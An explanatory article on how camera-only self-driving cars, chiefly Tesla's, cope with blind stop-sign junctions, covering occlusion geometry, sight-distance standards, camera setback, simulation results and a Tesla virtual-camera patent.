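# Camera-only driving at blind intersections: sight lines, camera placement and comparison with human drivers and ranging sensors

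## What a car can and cannot see from a side street

A blind intersection is a road junction where an obstacle such as a parked van, wall or hedge hides the traffic on one road from a driver waiting on the other. Human drivers get through such junctions by rolling forward, leaning and looking again. An automated car must rely on the sensors its maker has fixed to it. Tesla's cars are the best-documented example of a camera-only system, meaning a driving system that senses its surroundings with cameras and uses neither lidar (laser pulses) nor radar (radio waves).

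In this example, a car waits at a stop sign where a narrow side street meets a two-lane main road in the United States. Vans parked along the near kerb of the main road, right up to the corner on both sides, block most of the view to the left and right. The car must yield to the cross traffic beyond the vans, which has no stop sign and travels at 35 mph, or about 51 feet (16 metres) per second.

In 2022, the latest year in the Federal Highway Administration's *About Intersection Safety*, 12,036 of 42,514 US road deaths (28 percent) involved an intersection or a driveway. Only about a third of those 12,036 people died at junctions with traffic lights, so most died at places more like the one above, with a stop sign, a yield sign or nothing at all. Blind junctions must account for less than 28 percent of road deaths, but the table doesn't show how much less because it doesn't separate out crashes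 in which something blocked a view.

### Line of sight

A camera records only the light that reaches its lens, and light travels in straight lines. If a van blocks the line between the lens and an approaching car, the image shows the van instead of the car, which engineers call occlusion. Higher resolution and better image processing do not help, because the car is not in the image.

As a rough example, suppose the camera at the stop sign is 10 feet behind the traffic-side edge of the vans, with 6 feet between it and the end of either van. The camera's line of sight past the corner of the left-hand van reaches the middle of the near lane, 6 feet beyond the van, only about 10 feet up the road. A vehicle at 35 mph covers that distance in a fifth of a second. To the right, where the traffic keeps to the far lane, the distance is about 17 feet. Even the best camera would give no useful warning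 from this position. The view improves as the car edges forward, and how soon it improves depends on where the cameras are mounted on the body.

The same geometry applies to a driver's eye and to lidar. Lidar light has to travel to the target and back along the same line, so a pulse aimed at the hidden car reflects off the van, and the sensor measures the distance to the van instead.

Radar can sometimes detect vehicles that are hidden from direct view. Its radio waves pass through plastic trim and some foliage, and an echo occasionally reaches the sensor from underneath a vehicle or off a nearby wall. But sheet metal reflects radio waves, so a delivery van blocks most of them. Echoes that have bounced also tend to arrive from the wrong direction, which makes it hard to tell what is coming and in which lane.

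Some obstructions block less of the view than a van does. A thin hedge has gaps, a parked saloon has windows, and a tall driver may see over the saloon's roof. At night, the headlights of a hidden car may also brighten a wall across the road. A camera can record that glow just as a person can notice it, and the glow suggests that a vehicle is there.

### What each sensor measures

Once the line is clear, the sensors differ a good deal in what they deliver.

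Each pixel in a camera image records the colour and brightness of light arriving from one direction, but not how far away the light came from. A car 100 feet away and a car twice as large 200 feet away cover the same pixels, so a single image cannot distinguish them. Software has to infer distance from the usual size of a car, the point in the image where the tyres meet the road, the overlap between two cameras, or the way the image changes from one frame to the next. It then has to infer speed from how the car's size in the image or its estimated position changes over time.

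Tesla's system builds a model of the area around the car from images taken by cameras at the front, rear, left and right, according to *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)*, a page of the Model S owner's manual. Tesla also tells European buyers that the Model 3 and Model Y built for their market have no radar.

Lidar measures distance directly by sending out a short laser pulse and timing its return. The distance is half the round-trip time multiplied by the speed of light. For a car 200 feet away, the round trip takes about 0.4 microseconds. Repeating this in many directions produces a cloud of points, each with a known position. Most car lidars don't measure speed at each point, so software calculates it by comparing successive clouds.

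Radar also measures distance, from the delay of a radio echo, and it measures closing speed too. The echo from an approaching target comes back at a slightly higher frequency than the radar sent out (the Doppler effect, which also raises the pitch of an approaching siren). At 77 gigahertz, a common frequency for car radars, a vehicle closing at 35 mph shifts the echo by about 8 kilohertz. The shift gives the target's speed along the line between it and the radar, which is close to full speed for a car coming down the main road towards a junction and close to zero for one passing straight across the front bumper.

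Lidar and radar are called ranging sensors because they measure distance directly. How accurate each is on a real approaching car, and how closely a camera can match it, are separate questions from whether the car is in view.

Companies disagree sharply about whether ranging sensors are worth having. Potter's *Elon Musk Says Gray Kittens Are Grounding Tesla Robotaxis At Night* (October 2026) reports that Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, dismissed lidar as "a fool's errand" in 2019 and now argues that cameras can work very well in the dark with the right software. The robotaxi company Waymo's sixth-generation system has 13 cameras, four lidars and six radars. Waymo's Dmitri Dolgov argues that the safety of camera-only systems levels off too early, no matter how many miles and how much training they accumulate.

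Most of the argument over cameras and lidar has no bearing on whether a car can see past the parked vans. A Waymo lidar mounted exactly where a Tesla camera sits, 10 feet behind the edge of the parked vehicles, would measure the nearest van very accurately but would not detect the car behind it. A lidar farther forward on the body would see past the van sooner, but so would a camera in the same place. Ranging sensors could be worth their price at this junction once the approaching car is in view and the system needs to know its distance and closing speed.

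### Hidden, mismeasured, or misjudged

So a car can fail at the stop sign for quite different reasons, and arguments about cameras often run them together.

A sensor cannot measure a car that is out of its line of sight. If a parked van hides an approaching car, the sensor detects the van instead. Tesla's *Full Self-Driving (Supervised) Limitations*, another manual page, warns that the system may fail to detect objects because of "camera occlusion, angle, or coverage limitations". Coverage limitations arise where no camera points in a given direction, and they also leave the software unable to see the approaching car. The remedy is to move the car or the sensor, or to clear the obstruction from the corner.

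A camera can measure an object poorly even when its line of sight is clear. Musk said in October that Tesla's Austin robotaxis stop running at 11 p.m. because the company was trying to avoid "grey kittens on grey tarmac in the dark". Nothing blocks the camera's view of such a kitten, but it contrasts too little with the road. Potter also notes that the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal road-safety regulator, is investigating 3.2 million Teslas over crashes in poor visibility while the company's driving software was in use.

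At the stop sign, the same weakness would produce a wrong estimate. If the waiting car has moved up far enough for its cameras to pick up a vehicle 200 feet away, and the software estimates that vehicle's speed at 35 mph, it would expect the vehicle to arrive in 3.9 seconds. At an actual speed of 45 mph, the vehicle would arrive in 3.0 seconds. The waiting car would have nearly a second less than it calculated, even though nothing blocked its view. A ranging sensor might well have caught this error.

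Driving software can make a poor decision even when every measurement is correct, if it treats road it cannot see as clear. Suppose the cameras cover 150 feet of the near lane, all of it empty, and the software pulls out as though the lane beyond were empty too. A vehicle just out of view, travelling at 35 mph, would arrive in about three seconds, which gives a car starting from rest little time to get out of its way. Software can also be too cautious. If it assumes there is a speeding car behind every van, it could wait at the sign indefinitely.

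TRI, Toyota's research institute, describes a model that Toyota and MIT researchers built for merging at junctions with obstructed views. The model takes nearby obstructions, sensor noise and error, the speed of other cars and the attentiveness of their drivers as separate inputs. It uses them to estimate the risk, and its output is a recommendation to stop, pull into traffic or nudge forward to gather more data. The third option means that when an obstruction such as a van leaves too short a view, the car can make a small move to see more before it commits to merging.

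One way to classify a failure is to imagine a perfect sensor mounted where the real one was. If the perfect sensor would also have detected nothing, the car had no line of sight. If it would have detected a vehicle that the real system missed or misjudged, the measurement was at fault. If the system already had enough information to justify waiting, the decision was bad, even if something else also went wrong. These causes can overlap. A car that pulls out and hits a vehicle it could not detect had no line of sight, but a more cautious planner might have waited.

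*Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst* (2026), a paper on how automated cars should plan around hidden areas, bases three intersection scenarios on recent accidents in which large vehicles such as trucks blocked the view and another road user suddenly emerged. It also cites accidents involving driverless cars with US deployment permits. The accident reports assign no blame, and neither the automated nor the human-driven vehicles managed to avoid the collisions. These accidents are decent evidence that blocked views are hard for both people and software. They don't show that cameras do worse than lidar in these situations, because that comparison would require knowing which sensors each car had and how often each got through safely.

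### With and without a driver

Whether a person is also watching the road matters a great deal. In supervised operation, the software steers, accelerates and brakes while a person in the driver's seat keeps watch and remains responsible for the car. In driverless operation, nobody in the car has to keep watch or take responsibility for it.

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, had 1.7 million paying users worldwide by the company's shareholder meeting on December 3, 2026 (刘, 2026, *特斯拉股东大会划重点*). Version 15 began reaching early-access users in November. Tesla credits it with a 25-fold drop in critical interventions by drivers but has not given the baseline (Nedelea, *Tesla FSD V15 Makes Your Drive Look Like Grand Theft Auto*). Tesla tells drivers to be ready to act at once "especially around blind corners, crossing intersections, and in narrow driving situations", and it lists turns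 across fast traffic without a protecting signal among the cases that may need intervention. A driver supervising FSD at a stop sign sees the road from a different position than the cameras and can lean forward or press the brake.

The Austin robotaxis have no such observer. In August, Bonk (2026) reported in *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised* that the fleet appeared to be running fully autonomously. In September Tesla added the Cybercab, a two-seater with no steering wheel or pedals. By mid-November the company was serving eight cities in Texas and Florida, according to the list in Kothari's *The Tesla Cybercab Is Now Available In Dallas*. Its cars in the San Francisco Bay Area still carry supervising drivers because California requires them.

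Lambert (2026) reports in *Tesla skipped the most important shareholder question on its earnings call* that Tesla used its October call to promise unsupervised driving in customers' cars for 2027. Musk has since said that the company will sell "a few" Cybercabs to the public in December 2026. Levin reports in *Tesla Will Sell 'A Few' Cybercabs This Month, Elon Musk Says* that these will work only inside set zones and that Tesla has not finished the software for private ownership.

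## How far along the road the car must see before it pulls out

A car at a stop sign has to see far enough along the main road that nothing beyond its view can reach it before it has turned and picked up speed. Highway engineers call this the sight distance and have a standard method for calculating it, which they use mostly to decide where to ban parking or cut back hedges. The result is also a reasonable first estimate of how far an automated car's cameras need to see.

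### The sight triangle

Most US states follow the design manual of AASHTO, the national association of state highway officials. The Michigan Department of Transportation's *Sight Distance Guidelines* (2015) describes the manual's method. An engineer draws a triangle on the road plan, with corners at the waiting driver's eye, an approaching car in the middle of its lane, and the point where their paths cross. Nothing inside the triangle should block the driver's view. Each side street has one triangle to the left and one to the right.

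The method normally puts the eye 18 feet back from the edge of the nearest traffic lane, with 10 feet between the lane and the front bumper and 8 feet between the bumper and the eye. Where something restricts the view, drivers stop with the bumper 6.5 feet or less from the lane, so the guidelines allow the eye to be placed 14.5 feet back. The Florida Department of Transportation uses 14.5 feet as its minimum, and Caltrans, California's equivalent, requires at least 15 feet in its *Highway Design Manual* (2022). A camera nearer the bumper than a driver's eye would be closer to the lane and see farther along the road.

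Both the driver's eye and the target point on the approaching car are 3.5 feet above the road. About 85 percent of American passenger cars are taller than 4.35 feet, so a parked car blocks the line of sight between these points nearly as well as a van does.

The length of the triangle along the main road comes from a short formula:

sight distance in feet = 1.47 × speed in mph × time gap in seconds

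The distance the car must see along the road is the speed of cross traffic multiplied by the time gap, which is the number of seconds before the next vehicle reaches the car's path. For a passenger car on a two-lane road, AASHTO uses a gap of 7.5 seconds for a left turn and 6.5 seconds for a right turn or for driving straight across. At the stop sign in the example, where cross traffic travels at 35 mph, a left turn needs 1.47 × 35 × 7.5, or about 386 feet (118 metres). The 1.47 converts miles per hour to feet per second.

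| Speed of cross traffic | Left turn (7.5 s) | Right turn or crossing (6.5 s) | Stopping sight distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 mph | 276 ft (84 m) | 239 ft (73 m) | 155 ft (47 m) |
| 35 mph | 386 ft (118 m) | 334 ft (102 m) | 250 ft (76 m) |
| 45 mph | 496 ft (151 m) | 430 ft (131 m) | 360 ft (110 m) |

The last column gives the distance a driver on the main road needs to stop, allowing 2.5 seconds to react and then firm braking. Michigan's guidelines treat this as the minimum sight distance. It is enough for drivers to avoid a collision, but the driver on the main road may have to brake for the car pulling out.

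A left-turning car may not need the full 7.5 seconds in both directions. It has to join the traffic from the right but only crosses the path of traffic from the left, for which Caltrans accepts 6.5 seconds.

A driver whose eye is 14.5 feet back can see less than 9 feet up the near lane past the parked vans. A 386-foot view to the left would require removing every vehicle parked within about 270 feet of the side street, or roughly a dozen parking spaces.

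### Where the 7.5 seconds comes from

The time gaps are based on how human drivers behave. Harwood, Mason and Brydia (1999), in *Design policies for sight distance at stop-controlled intersections based on gap acceptance*, ran field studies of the gaps that drivers accept and recommended 7.5 seconds for passenger cars. The National Academies' *Human Factors Guidelines for Road Systems* (2025) explains the reasoning. The critical gap is the one that average drivers accept half the time, and if drivers are willing to use a gap of that size, the junction should let them see far enough to recognise it. The 7.5-second figure therefore reflects drivers' choices rather than a measured boundary between safe and unsafe, and many drivers would reject a gap of that size.

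Other studies give quite different numbers. *Analyzing Intersection Gap Acceptance Behavior with Naturalistic Driving Data* (Li, Hao and colleagues, 2022) used recordings from instrumented cars on 466 ordinary trips through 60 T-junctions in Washington state and North Carolina. It found critical gaps of 6.2 seconds for left turns and 5.3 seconds for right turns. An earlier study it cites, with 3,526 left-turn decisions, found a critical gap of 8.2 seconds for left turns. At 35 mph, the two-second difference between the left-turn results is about 100 feet of road.

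Some of this variation comes from the drivers. Older drivers want a gap about a second longer than younger ones do, and people accept shorter gaps the longer they have waited. Drivers also seem to rely more on an approaching car's distance than on its speed, which makes fast traffic especially dangerous. According to the National Academies, a misjudged gap or speed was a factor in 30 to 36 percent of left-turn crashes in one analysis. NCHRP, the national road-research programme, reports that at junctions with a stop sign on the side road, bad gap choices generally cause more crashes than ignoring the sign does.

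The accepted gaps also depend on vehicles on the main road slowing down. When drivers turned into gaps of less than 10 seconds, the approaching vehicles slowed by a median of 31 percent. A gap can therefore look adequate in the field data even though it might have been too short if the approaching vehicle had kept its speed.

### The minimum for an automated car

An automated car doesn't have to copy human habits. Its minimum gap depends on how hard it accelerates, how far it must travel to get clear, and what margin its designers add.

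Driving straight across is the simplest case. From rest, a car with steady acceleration *a* covers a distance *d* in a time

*t* = √(2*d* ÷ *a*)

If the car's bumper starts 6.5 feet short of the main road, the car must cover those 6.5 feet, two 12-foot lanes and its own length of perhaps 16 feet, or 46.5 feet, to get its tail out of the far lane. The National Academies give 1.46 m/s² (4.8 ft/s²) as the average acceleration of turning drivers, and at that rate the crossing takes 4.4 seconds. The software also needs time to react. Half a second is an assumption found in the literature, according to the survey *Perception and Sensing for Autonomous Vehicles Under Adverse Weather Conditions* (2021). Adding that and one second of clearance gives 5.9 seconds, in which approaching traffic at 35 mph covers 303 feet, a little under the 334 feet in the standard. At 3 m/s², which is brisk but well within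 an electric car's ability, the total falls to 4.6 seconds and 235 feet.

A left turn is harder because the car ends up in front of traffic from the right. Its tail leaves the near lane after about the same 4.4 seconds, but it is then moving much more slowly than that traffic and needs enough room to reach 35 mph before the next vehicle catches up. It also can't use all its acceleration in the bend. Sideways acceleration in the left turns that Li and colleagues recorded peaked at about 2.5 m/s², which corresponds to roughly 10 mph on a tight curve of 25-foot radius.

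At the average human rate of acceleration, the car takes 3.1 seconds to reach 10 mph, 2.0 seconds to finish the curve and 7.7 seconds to reach 35 mph. In those 12.7 seconds (with rounding) it covers 304 feet, while a vehicle holding 35 mph covers 653 feet, gaining about 348 feet on it. The shape of the turn and the length of the car add 30 feet, and the same 1.5 seconds for reaction and clearance adds 77 feet. The car must therefore see about 455 feet along the road, or 8.9 seconds at 35 mph.

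| Speed of cross traffic | US standard | Calculated, average human acceleration | Calculated, brisk acceleration (3 m/s²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 mph | 276 ft (7.5 s) | 270 ft (7.3 s) | 215 ft (5.8 s) |
| 35 mph | 386 ft (7.5 s) | 455 ft (8.9 s) | 345 ft (6.7 s) |
| 45 mph | 496 ft (7.5 s) | 685 ft (10.4 s) | 495 ft (7.5 s) |

These are rough figures for a dry, level road, and they assume the car measures the speed of cross traffic exactly. Even so, a car that pulls away like an average driver, and doesn't rely on other drivers slowing down, needs more road at 35 mph than the standard provides, so the standard doesn't automatically give a machine extra margin. The calculated gap also grows with speed, because the car takes longer to match faster traffic, while the standard stays at 7.5 seconds. Approaching drivers probably make up much of the difference by braking.

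Accelerating briskly can shorten the distance a car needs to see by over 100 feet when cross traffic is moving at 35 mph, but automated cars don't necessarily drive that way. *Automated Vehicles at Unsignalized Intersections* (Rahmani, Calvert and colleagues, 2024) compared automated and human-driven cars at all-way stops. The automated cars kept larger safety margins, and this caution could surprise human drivers. Waymo's and Lyft's cars also behaved noticeably differently from each other. Hard acceleration is uncomfortable for passengers and leaves less time to notice a pedestrian on the far side of the turn.

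Regulators can start from the other driver instead, and ask whether the approaching car could still stop. A 2021 draft of the EU rules for automated cars required cross traffic to be at least four seconds away at any speed. Elli and Weast (2021), in *Analysis of draft EU ADS Performance Requirements*, objected that a fixed time is needlessly long in slow city traffic. The two, who worked at the chipmaker Intel, proposed a minimum that varies with speed:

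minimum time = speed ÷ (2 × braking rate) + reaction time

The speed, braking rate and reaction time are all those of the approaching driver. The final European Union rule uses the same quantities, capping braking at 3 m/s² and setting the reaction time at 1.5 seconds. In Elli and Weast's formula, those values give 4.1 seconds at 35 mph, or about 211 feet. That is far less than the left-turn distances above because it is a minimum that assumes the approaching driver brakes. Under the EU rule, traffic with priority should also not have to slow down at all, with exceptions for crossing movements only where heavy traffic justifies them.

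### Faster traffic, slower starts, wider roads and hills

Speeding cross traffic leaves the car less time to pull out. A vehicle doing 45 mph in the example's 35 mph traffic covers the standard 386 feet in 5.8 seconds instead of 7.5. To allow for this, the Oregon Department of Transportation (2017) bases its sight distances on speeds 5 to 15 mph above the posted limit. On a road with a 35 mph limit, that would increase the view needed for a left turn to between 440 and 550 feet.

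When traffic is moving at 35 mph, each second of hesitation after the decision to go adds 51 feet to the distance the car must see. Slow acceleration adds more. In one study that the National Academies cite, younger drivers took 12 to 14 seconds to enter the road and reach 35 mph, while older drivers took 16 to 19.

On a wider road, the car spends longer in the path of traffic from the left. AASHTO adds half a second for each extra lane that a left-turning car must cross, so a four-lane road needs a gap of 8.0 seconds, or 412 feet at 35 mph. Henrico County, Virginia, requires 430 feet at that speed where the main road is 67 feet wide (*Traffic Policies Sight Distance*, 2023).

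If the side street climbs to the junction at more than 3 percent, AASHTO adds 0.2 seconds to the left-turn gap for each percent of slope, so a 4 percent climb at the example junction raises the required sight distance to 427 feet. An electric car can compensate for much of this by applying more torque, provided its tyres grip. Accelerating faster doesn't help the car see past a crest on the main road, where the road surface itself hides approaching vehicles.

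With these allowances combined, the formula gives 582 feet for a left turn from a 4 percent climb onto a four-lane road with 45 mph traffic, about 50 percent more than in the original example.

### Junctions that fall short

Many older junctions fall far short of these distances, and engineers don't always have to bring them up to standard. Caltrans does not apply its corner sight distance requirements to urban driveways without traffic lights, and it has separate guidance for some kinds of work on existing roads.

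People use such places every day by edging out slowly and relying on other drivers to be careful. If the view falls between the stopping distance and the full standard, a driver on the main road can usually brake in time for someone who pulls out too soon. If the view is shorter than the stopping distance, avoiding a crash depends on the main-road driver already going slowly or leaving room. The vans make that less likely because they also hide the waiting car from drivers on the main road.

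A 2017 crash at traffic lights in Tempe, Arizona, involved much the same sight problem. *Safe Operation of Automated Vehicles in Intersections* (Germbek, Kurzhanskiy and colleagues, 2018) describes how a Honda driver turned left across three lanes, two of them full of stopped cars. She could see only 10 feet of the third lane, found it empty and concluded that nothing was coming. An automated Uber Volvo was approaching in that lane at 38 mph. The stopped cars hid the Honda until the Volvo was within 10 feet of the stop line, and the Volvo would have needed 49 feet to stop even with very hard braking. The Volvo had the right of way, but it entered on a yellow light at close to the speed limit, where a human driver would probably have slowed down.

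## Where the cameras sit and how far the car must nose out

Under the US standard, a left turn from the stop sign needs a view of 386 feet, but a camera 10 feet behind the vans' edge sees about 10 feet. The car has to roll forward to see farther, and how far it must roll depends almost entirely on the setback, the distance from the front bumper back to the camera.

### Why the camera must be level with the corner

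Three distances determine how much a camera can see past a corner:

- *w* is the sideways distance from the camera to the corner of the obstruction.
- *r* is how far the camera must still move forward to draw level with that corner.
- *d* is the distance from the corner onward to the middle of the lane that carries the traffic.

The last clear line of sight grazes the corner and meets the lane at a distance *x* up the road.

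That line forms the long side of two right-angled triangles. The small one runs from the camera to the corner and measures *r* by *w*. The large one runs from the camera to the lane and measures *d* + *r* by *x*. Their angles are the same, so their sides are in proportion:

*x* ÷ (*d* + *r*) = *w* ÷ *r*

Rearranging gives the visible distance, and then the position the camera needs for a given view:

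*x* = *w*(*d* + *r*) ÷ *r*

*r* = *wd* ÷ (*x* − *w*)

*Occlusion-aware speed and road position planning for autonomous vehicles* (Narksri, 2022), a doctoral thesis from Nagoya University, uses the same relation for junctions between walls.

For traffic from the left in the example, *w* and *d* are both 6 feet. A camera 5 feet short of the vans' edge sees 13 feet up the lane. At 1 foot short it sees 42 feet, and at 6 inches it sees 78 feet. To see the full 386 feet, it has to be just over an inch from the edge. A car creeping at 1 mph covers the 5 inches between those last two positions in about 0.3 seconds.

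A roomier corner makes little difference. If a hedge ends 3 metres to the side of the camera and 4 metres short of the middle of the near lane, *r* is 12 ÷ 115, or about 0.1 metres, for a view of 118 metres (386 feet).

Accepting a shorter sight distance hardly reduces how far the car must nose out either. At the 211 feet that Elli and Weast's formula gives with the EU's values, the camera could stop 2 inches short of the vans instead of 1. The choice of sight-distance standard matters much more for how many parking spaces a city removes.

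Real corners are too rounded for an inch to matter, so in practice the camera has to be level with the corner. The intrusion, or how far the bumper has passed the edge of the obstruction by then, roughly equals the camera's setback from the bumper.

### The cameras on a Tesla

Tesla's *Cameras*, an owner's manual page with a version for each model, lists eight outside cameras on the Model Y: two behind the windscreen above the mirror, one in each door pillar, one on each front fender, one above the rear number plate and one on the front bumper above the grille. The Cybertruck version lists much the same set, with the fender cameras above the front wheels. The Model 3 version lists the bumper camera as "if equipped", and the Model S version doesn't include one.

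The windscreen cameras face forward and the rear camera faces backward. The fender cameras point towards the rear at about 45 degrees, mainly to cover the blind spots, according to the *Tesla Guide* on Not a Tesla App, a site for owners. The cameras in the B-pillars, the posts between the front and rear doors, face to the side and forward. Tesla describes the bumper camera as front-facing.

The B-pillar cameras therefore provide the main view of cross traffic. None of these lists includes a side-facing camera at the nose, where the setback would be close to zero.

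Barazzetti, Previtali and Roncoroni (2026), in *3D Modeling and Rendering with a Tesla Model 3 Highland*, worked with the car's recorded video and found that the pillar cameras complete a 360-degree view. Even with cameras covering every direction, the one pointing left may still sit too far back to see past a van.

The Cybercab appears to use the same camera layout. Tesla's *Cybercab 2026+ Emergency Response Guide* (2026) shows cameras on the front fenders, refers to a camera in the B-pillar and notes that the car has no side mirrors. The Tesla news site Teslarati reported in 2024 that the Cybercab would share the Model 3 and Model Y layout and add a front-bumper camera like the Cybertruck's. The Cybercab's proportions differ from those of the Model 3 and Model Y, so its pillar cameras may have a somewhat different setback.

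The manual warns in general terms that occlusion, angle and coverage may limit what FSD can see, as may an object's position or distance. The first three all apply at the stop sign. The van occludes the view, the fender camera sits well forward but is angled the wrong way, and no camera covers the sideways view from the nose.

### How far the nose goes out

In April 2019 Musk told investors that Tesla's cameras had "a better vantage point than a person". Driving Vision News, a trade publication, disputes this. It says the B-pillar cameras sit about 20 centimetres (8 inches) behind the driver's eyes and that, unlike a camera, a driver can lean forward.

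The US sight-distance method allows 8 feet from the front bumper to the driver's eye, which would put a B-pillar camera about 8.7 feet back. The best available figure for a leaning driver is anecdotal. In *Not enough cameras for FSD*, firsttruck, a member of a Cybertruck owners' forum, reported measurements from two Nissans. Leaning forward brought his eyes 24 to 32 inches ahead of the B-pillar, depending on the car and seat position. These measurements cover only one person in two cars, neither of them a Tesla, but they suggest that a leaning driver's eyes are 6.0 to 6.7 feet behind the bumper.

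The table gives the bumper's position when each viewpoint first has a 386-foot view to the left. The vans stand at the edge of the near lane, so any distance the bumper extends past them is also distance into traffic. In the roomier example, the hedge ends about 7 feet before the lane.

| Viewpoint | Setback | Intrusion past the vans | Bumper at the hedge corner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera in the bumper corner | 0.5 ft (assumed) | 0.4 ft | 7.0 ft short of the lane |
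| Fender camera, if it could see sideways | 5 ft (assumed) | 4.9 ft | 2.5 ft short of the lane |
| Driver leaning forward | 6.0–6.7 ft (forum anecdote) | 5.9–6.6 ft | 0.8–1.5 ft short of the lane |
| Driver sitting upright | 8 ft (US design allowance) | 7.9 ft | 0.5 ft into the lane |
| B-pillar camera | 8.7 ft (allowance plus 8 in) | 8.6 ft | 1.2 ft into the lane |

A shorter bonnet would reduce the last three setbacks equally, so the gap between the leaning driver and the pillar camera would stay at 2 feet or a little more.

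At the vans, neither the driver nor the Tesla gets an adequate view in time. A vehicle 6 feet wide in the middle of a 12-foot lane occupies the strip from 3 to 9 feet beyond the vans. By the time the B-pillar camera has its full view, the car's nose covers almost all of that strip. By the time a leaning driver has a full view, the nose covers about half of it, which would still cause a crash. If the bumper stops at 3 feet, just short of the strip, the driver sees 16 to 18 feet up the lane and the camera sees about 12. Traffic at 35 mph covers either distance in less than 0.4 seconds.

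At the hedge, all the viewpoints work. With the B-pillar camera, the bumper must extend about a foot into the lane, but that still leaves nearly 2 feet between the bumper and a vehicle in the middle of the lane.

If the obstruction ends about 3 to 5½ feet before the lane, a driver who leans can get a full view without putting the nose in the path of a vehicle centred in its lane, but a car that depends on B-pillar cameras can't. The geometry supports only the claim that cars running FSD have to nose out about 2 feet farther than a careful driver would, which at some junctions puts the nose in the path of traffic. Driving Vision News goes further and concludes that these cars cannot safely get through this kind of junction at all.

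With a long setback, approaching drivers can also see the car's nose before the car's sensors can detect them, as Narksri points out. This gives them a chance to slow down or move over, but it leaves it to the driver with priority to avoid a collision.

### A front-mounted sensor against a roof-mounted one

Narksri simulated the effect of setback. The car started 50 metres from the entrance to a blind junction, travelling at 8.3 metres per second (about 19 mph), and could accelerate or brake at 3 m/s². Its planning software allowed for hidden vehicles approaching at the same speed. Narksri placed the sensor either level with the front bumper or 2 metres behind it, as for a lidar on the roof, and assumed perfect detection in both positions. The simulation used two junctions, one with poor visibility, where both roads were 5 metres wide between the walls, and another where both were 15 metres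 wide.

| Roads | Sensor at the bumper: lowest speed | Sensor 2 m back: lowest speed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 m wide | 1.82 m/s | 0 (full stop) | 1.82 m/s |
| 15 m wide | 4.82 m/s | 3.32 m/s | 1.50 m/s |

On the narrow roads, the front-mounted sensor let the car slow to a fast walking pace and carry on. With the sensor on the roof, the car stopped and waited until the planner estimated that hidden drivers had seen it and would yield. On the wide roads, the car got through without stopping with either sensor position.

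Most of this follows from the formula. With the bumper at the entrance, a sensor 2 metres back sees only 5.6 metres along the narrow road, which a vehicle at 8.3 m/s covers in 0.7 seconds. On the wide road, the sensor sees 35.6 metres, which the same vehicle covers in 4.3 seconds. A sensor at the bumper is level with the corner, so the walls don't limit its view on either road.

This is good evidence that sensor position alone can change how a car behaves, because nothing else differed between the runs. The exact speeds depend on one planner and an error-free sensor. At a stop sign the car must stop anyway, so the benefit of a front-mounted sensor would be that the car could nose out less far and perhaps wait less.

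The roof sensor's 2 metres (6.6 feet) is about the same as the figure for a leaning driver and 2 feet less than the estimate for Tesla's pillar camera. A car with a single roof lidar would therefore also have to move most of its bonnet past the vans before the lidar could detect anything useful.

### What a virtual camera can and cannot do

On May 7, 2026, the US patent office published a Tesla application, US 2026/0127891, for a driving model with an "adjustable virtual camera". TeslaMagz's *Tesla plans to cure the self driving blind spot* reported that the method "completely eliminates the blind spots between the physical cameras". If those blind spots included the road behind a parked van, camera placement would matter much less.

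The application's abstract, in Justia's *Patents Assigned to Tesla, Inc*, describes software that extracts features from each camera's image and projects them into a shared three-dimensional space, as a camera at a chosen height would see them. The software then adds features from earlier images and locates the objects.

A granted Tesla patent with the same title and abstract, *Vision-based machine learning model for autonomous driving with adjustable virtual camera* (full text on the legal database Justia), gives more detail. Each pixel represents a ray leaving the camera, and the software assigns possible depths along it, such as 5 and 50 metres. The virtual camera sits 1 to 2 metres up for pedestrians and much higher for vehicles, at 15 or 20 metres in some versions. According to the patent, the greater height leads to "a reduction in object occlusions".

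A real camera on a 20-metre pole above the stop sign would see over the vans, but a virtual camera in the same position can't, because software builds its view only from what the real cameras recorded. Suppose the real cameras record exactly the same images throughout, whether the road behind the left-hand van is empty or has a car on it. The software must then produce the same virtual view in both cases. It can estimate that a car might be there, but it has no information about whether one is.

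The method does help when a lorry stretches across two cameras' pictures, because the software can detect it as one object instead of finding and joining two halves. Two vehicles that partly overlap in a picture get separate positions in the shared space if enough of each is visible. The high viewpoint also keeps distant traffic in the model better than a flat map of the car's immediate surroundings would. TeslaMagz's claim makes some sense for the seams between neighbouring cameras, but it doesn't hold for an area that no camera can see.

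The patent describes keeping 12 to 16 sets of image features from the previous 3 to 9 seconds, so that the software can track an object while something briefly hides it. If the waiting car's cameras had recorded a vehicle through a gap between two vans, the software could estimate when that vehicle would emerge. This does not help in the example, because the vans form an unbroken row and the cameras have no earlier view of approaching vehicles.

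Virtual cameras can also help one model work on many types of car, a use unrelated to detecting hidden traffic. *UniDrive* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) converts the images from differently arranged cameras into a standard set of virtual views. A manufacturer would then need to adjust the software less each time it moved the cameras.

### Nose cameras, wider lenses and lane position

A sideways-facing camera at each front corner would be the most effective change. If it were set back half a foot, it would have the full view past the vans when the bumper was only 5 inches into the lane. Mounting it in the headlight might add another foot, because the corners of most cars curve back, but the car would still be clear of a vehicle in the middle of the lane. firsttruck's claim that corner cameras would cut the necessary creep to "a couple of inches" is a little optimistic but basically right.

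Other manufacturers already put sensors there. Volvo's EX60 has a radar in each front corner, a camera in the nose emblem and side-view cameras on the door mirrors. In 2024 Teslarati published photographs of a Tesla Model 3 test car with a camera on its front bumper and side cameras at unusual angles, but they don't show what Tesla was testing.

Tesla's existing bumper camera, which Teslarati reports was added to the redesigned Model Y to help with FSD, is in nearly the right place, but it faces forward. A vehicle 386 feet up the road is 89 degrees from straight ahead, so a single forward-facing camera would need a lens that covers almost 180 degrees to see traffic from both directions. Another member of firsttruck's forum proposed a lens of 180 to 220 degrees. firsttruck objected that the edges of such a wide picture, where the cross traffic would appear, might be too unclear for judging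 distance and speed. Two cameras facing sideways avoid that problem.

A wider lens on the fender cameras would be a cheaper compromise. They point 45 degrees back from the side, so they need a field of view of at least 92 degrees to see straight down the main road, and somewhat more to give a useful picture. If they are about 5 feet from the bumper, the car would need to nose out at least a foot less than it does for a leaning driver. In *Is Tesla switching to new repeater cameras with wider angles?*, Armstrong says the YouTuber Mike Hoffman thought he saw this change in a video that a Tesla director posted. Others thought the footage came from a B-pillar camera, so it is weak evidence that Tesla made the change. Armstrong also mentions moving the pillar camera to the mirror housing, which would probably put it about level with a leaning driver's head, but the Cybercab has no mirrors.

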